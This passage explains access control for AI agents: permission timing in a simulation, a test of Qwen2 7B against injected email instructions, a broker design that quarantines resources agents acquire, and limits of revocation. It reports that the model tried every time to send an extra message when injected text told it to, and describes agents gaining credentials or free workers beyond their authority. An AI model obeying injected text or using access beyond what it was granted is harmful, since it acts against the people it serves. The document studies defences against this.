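| Added when needed, never removed | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Current step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four arrangements allowed every required step, but the simulation ran no model, so this means only that the permission was available when the workflow needed it. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2 7B handled a single email task in 24 runs. In 12 of them, injected text included an instruction to send a second message after the approved one, and the model tried to send it every time. The second message went out in all nine attacked runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three with permissions for the current step only. The model completed the required steps in all 24 runs.

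Real systems can approach the arrangement with no excess but probably can't match it, because the researchers told the software exactly what each step required. A company would have to work out those requirements itself, and the failures with Portico show what happens when it gets the timing wrong.

### When an allowed action creates new access

An agent's access can also grow during a task. Suppose the manager handling the recall lets the agent open an account with a parcel company to create return labels. The company issues an API key that lets the agent create labels and also book deliveries at the retailer's expense. The manager authorized the account, but nobody has decided whether the agent may book deliveries.

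Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that checks on a purchase cannot ensure that an agent stays within its authority. In their example, an agent is authorized to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only computer. The price, order and receipt are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A spending limit also misses free resources, such as four workers obtained through four free accounts when the task allows only one. Even if the retailer gets a refund, the credential that came with the purchase may still work.

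Their design treats the use of a new resource as a separate decision. A broker, which is trusted software between the agent and the provider, first quarantines whatever the provider returns. It then queries the provider about what the resource can do and compares the response with the task's limits and with everything the agent already has. It checks the combination because an agent might be allowed to read sensitive data or to publish documents, but not both. If the resource passes, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, never the credential itself. If the provider's response is unclear, the resource stays in quarantine.

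Some cloud companies already separate these decisions. Amazon, for instance, requires one permission to start a virtual computer and another to attach a particular role to it. Zhu and Wang want the same separation for accounts, credentials and other agents.

Their reference software accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, the software controlled containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves and assumed that every new resource passes through the broker. That assumption would fail if a parcel company emailed its API key to an inbox the agent can read.

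### What revocation can still stop

Dana may cancel a refund at any point, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that what a revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed. When AID-Guard works with a separate payment service, the cutoff is when AID-Guard records the request as submitted. A cancellation before then stops the refund. A later one blocks any new attempt, but the refund already submitted may still go through. Once the customer has the money, the retailer can only ask for it back. The retailer can't recall information at all after someone has received it.

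This is why the last check before an irreversible action is the most valuable. Repeated checks do slow an agent down. At AID-Guard's measured delay of about 4 seconds per action, 300 recall refunds would take an extra 20 minutes. That delay hardly matters for a job that runs until Friday, but it would annoy a customer waiting in a chat.

Interrupting people for approval has a greater downside than automated checks. Surapani and colleagues warn that approval fatigue can push people toward the broad, lasting permissions that short grants are meant to replace. For the recall, software can check before each refund that the manager's grant is still active and that the order still qualifies. It needs to ask her only if something relevant has changed, for example if a customer on the list has already received a replacement.

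A long task can also end halfway. If the manager revokes the grant after 150 of the 300 refunds, the agent stops issuing them, but she still has to decide what to do about the 150 customers who haven't been refunded.
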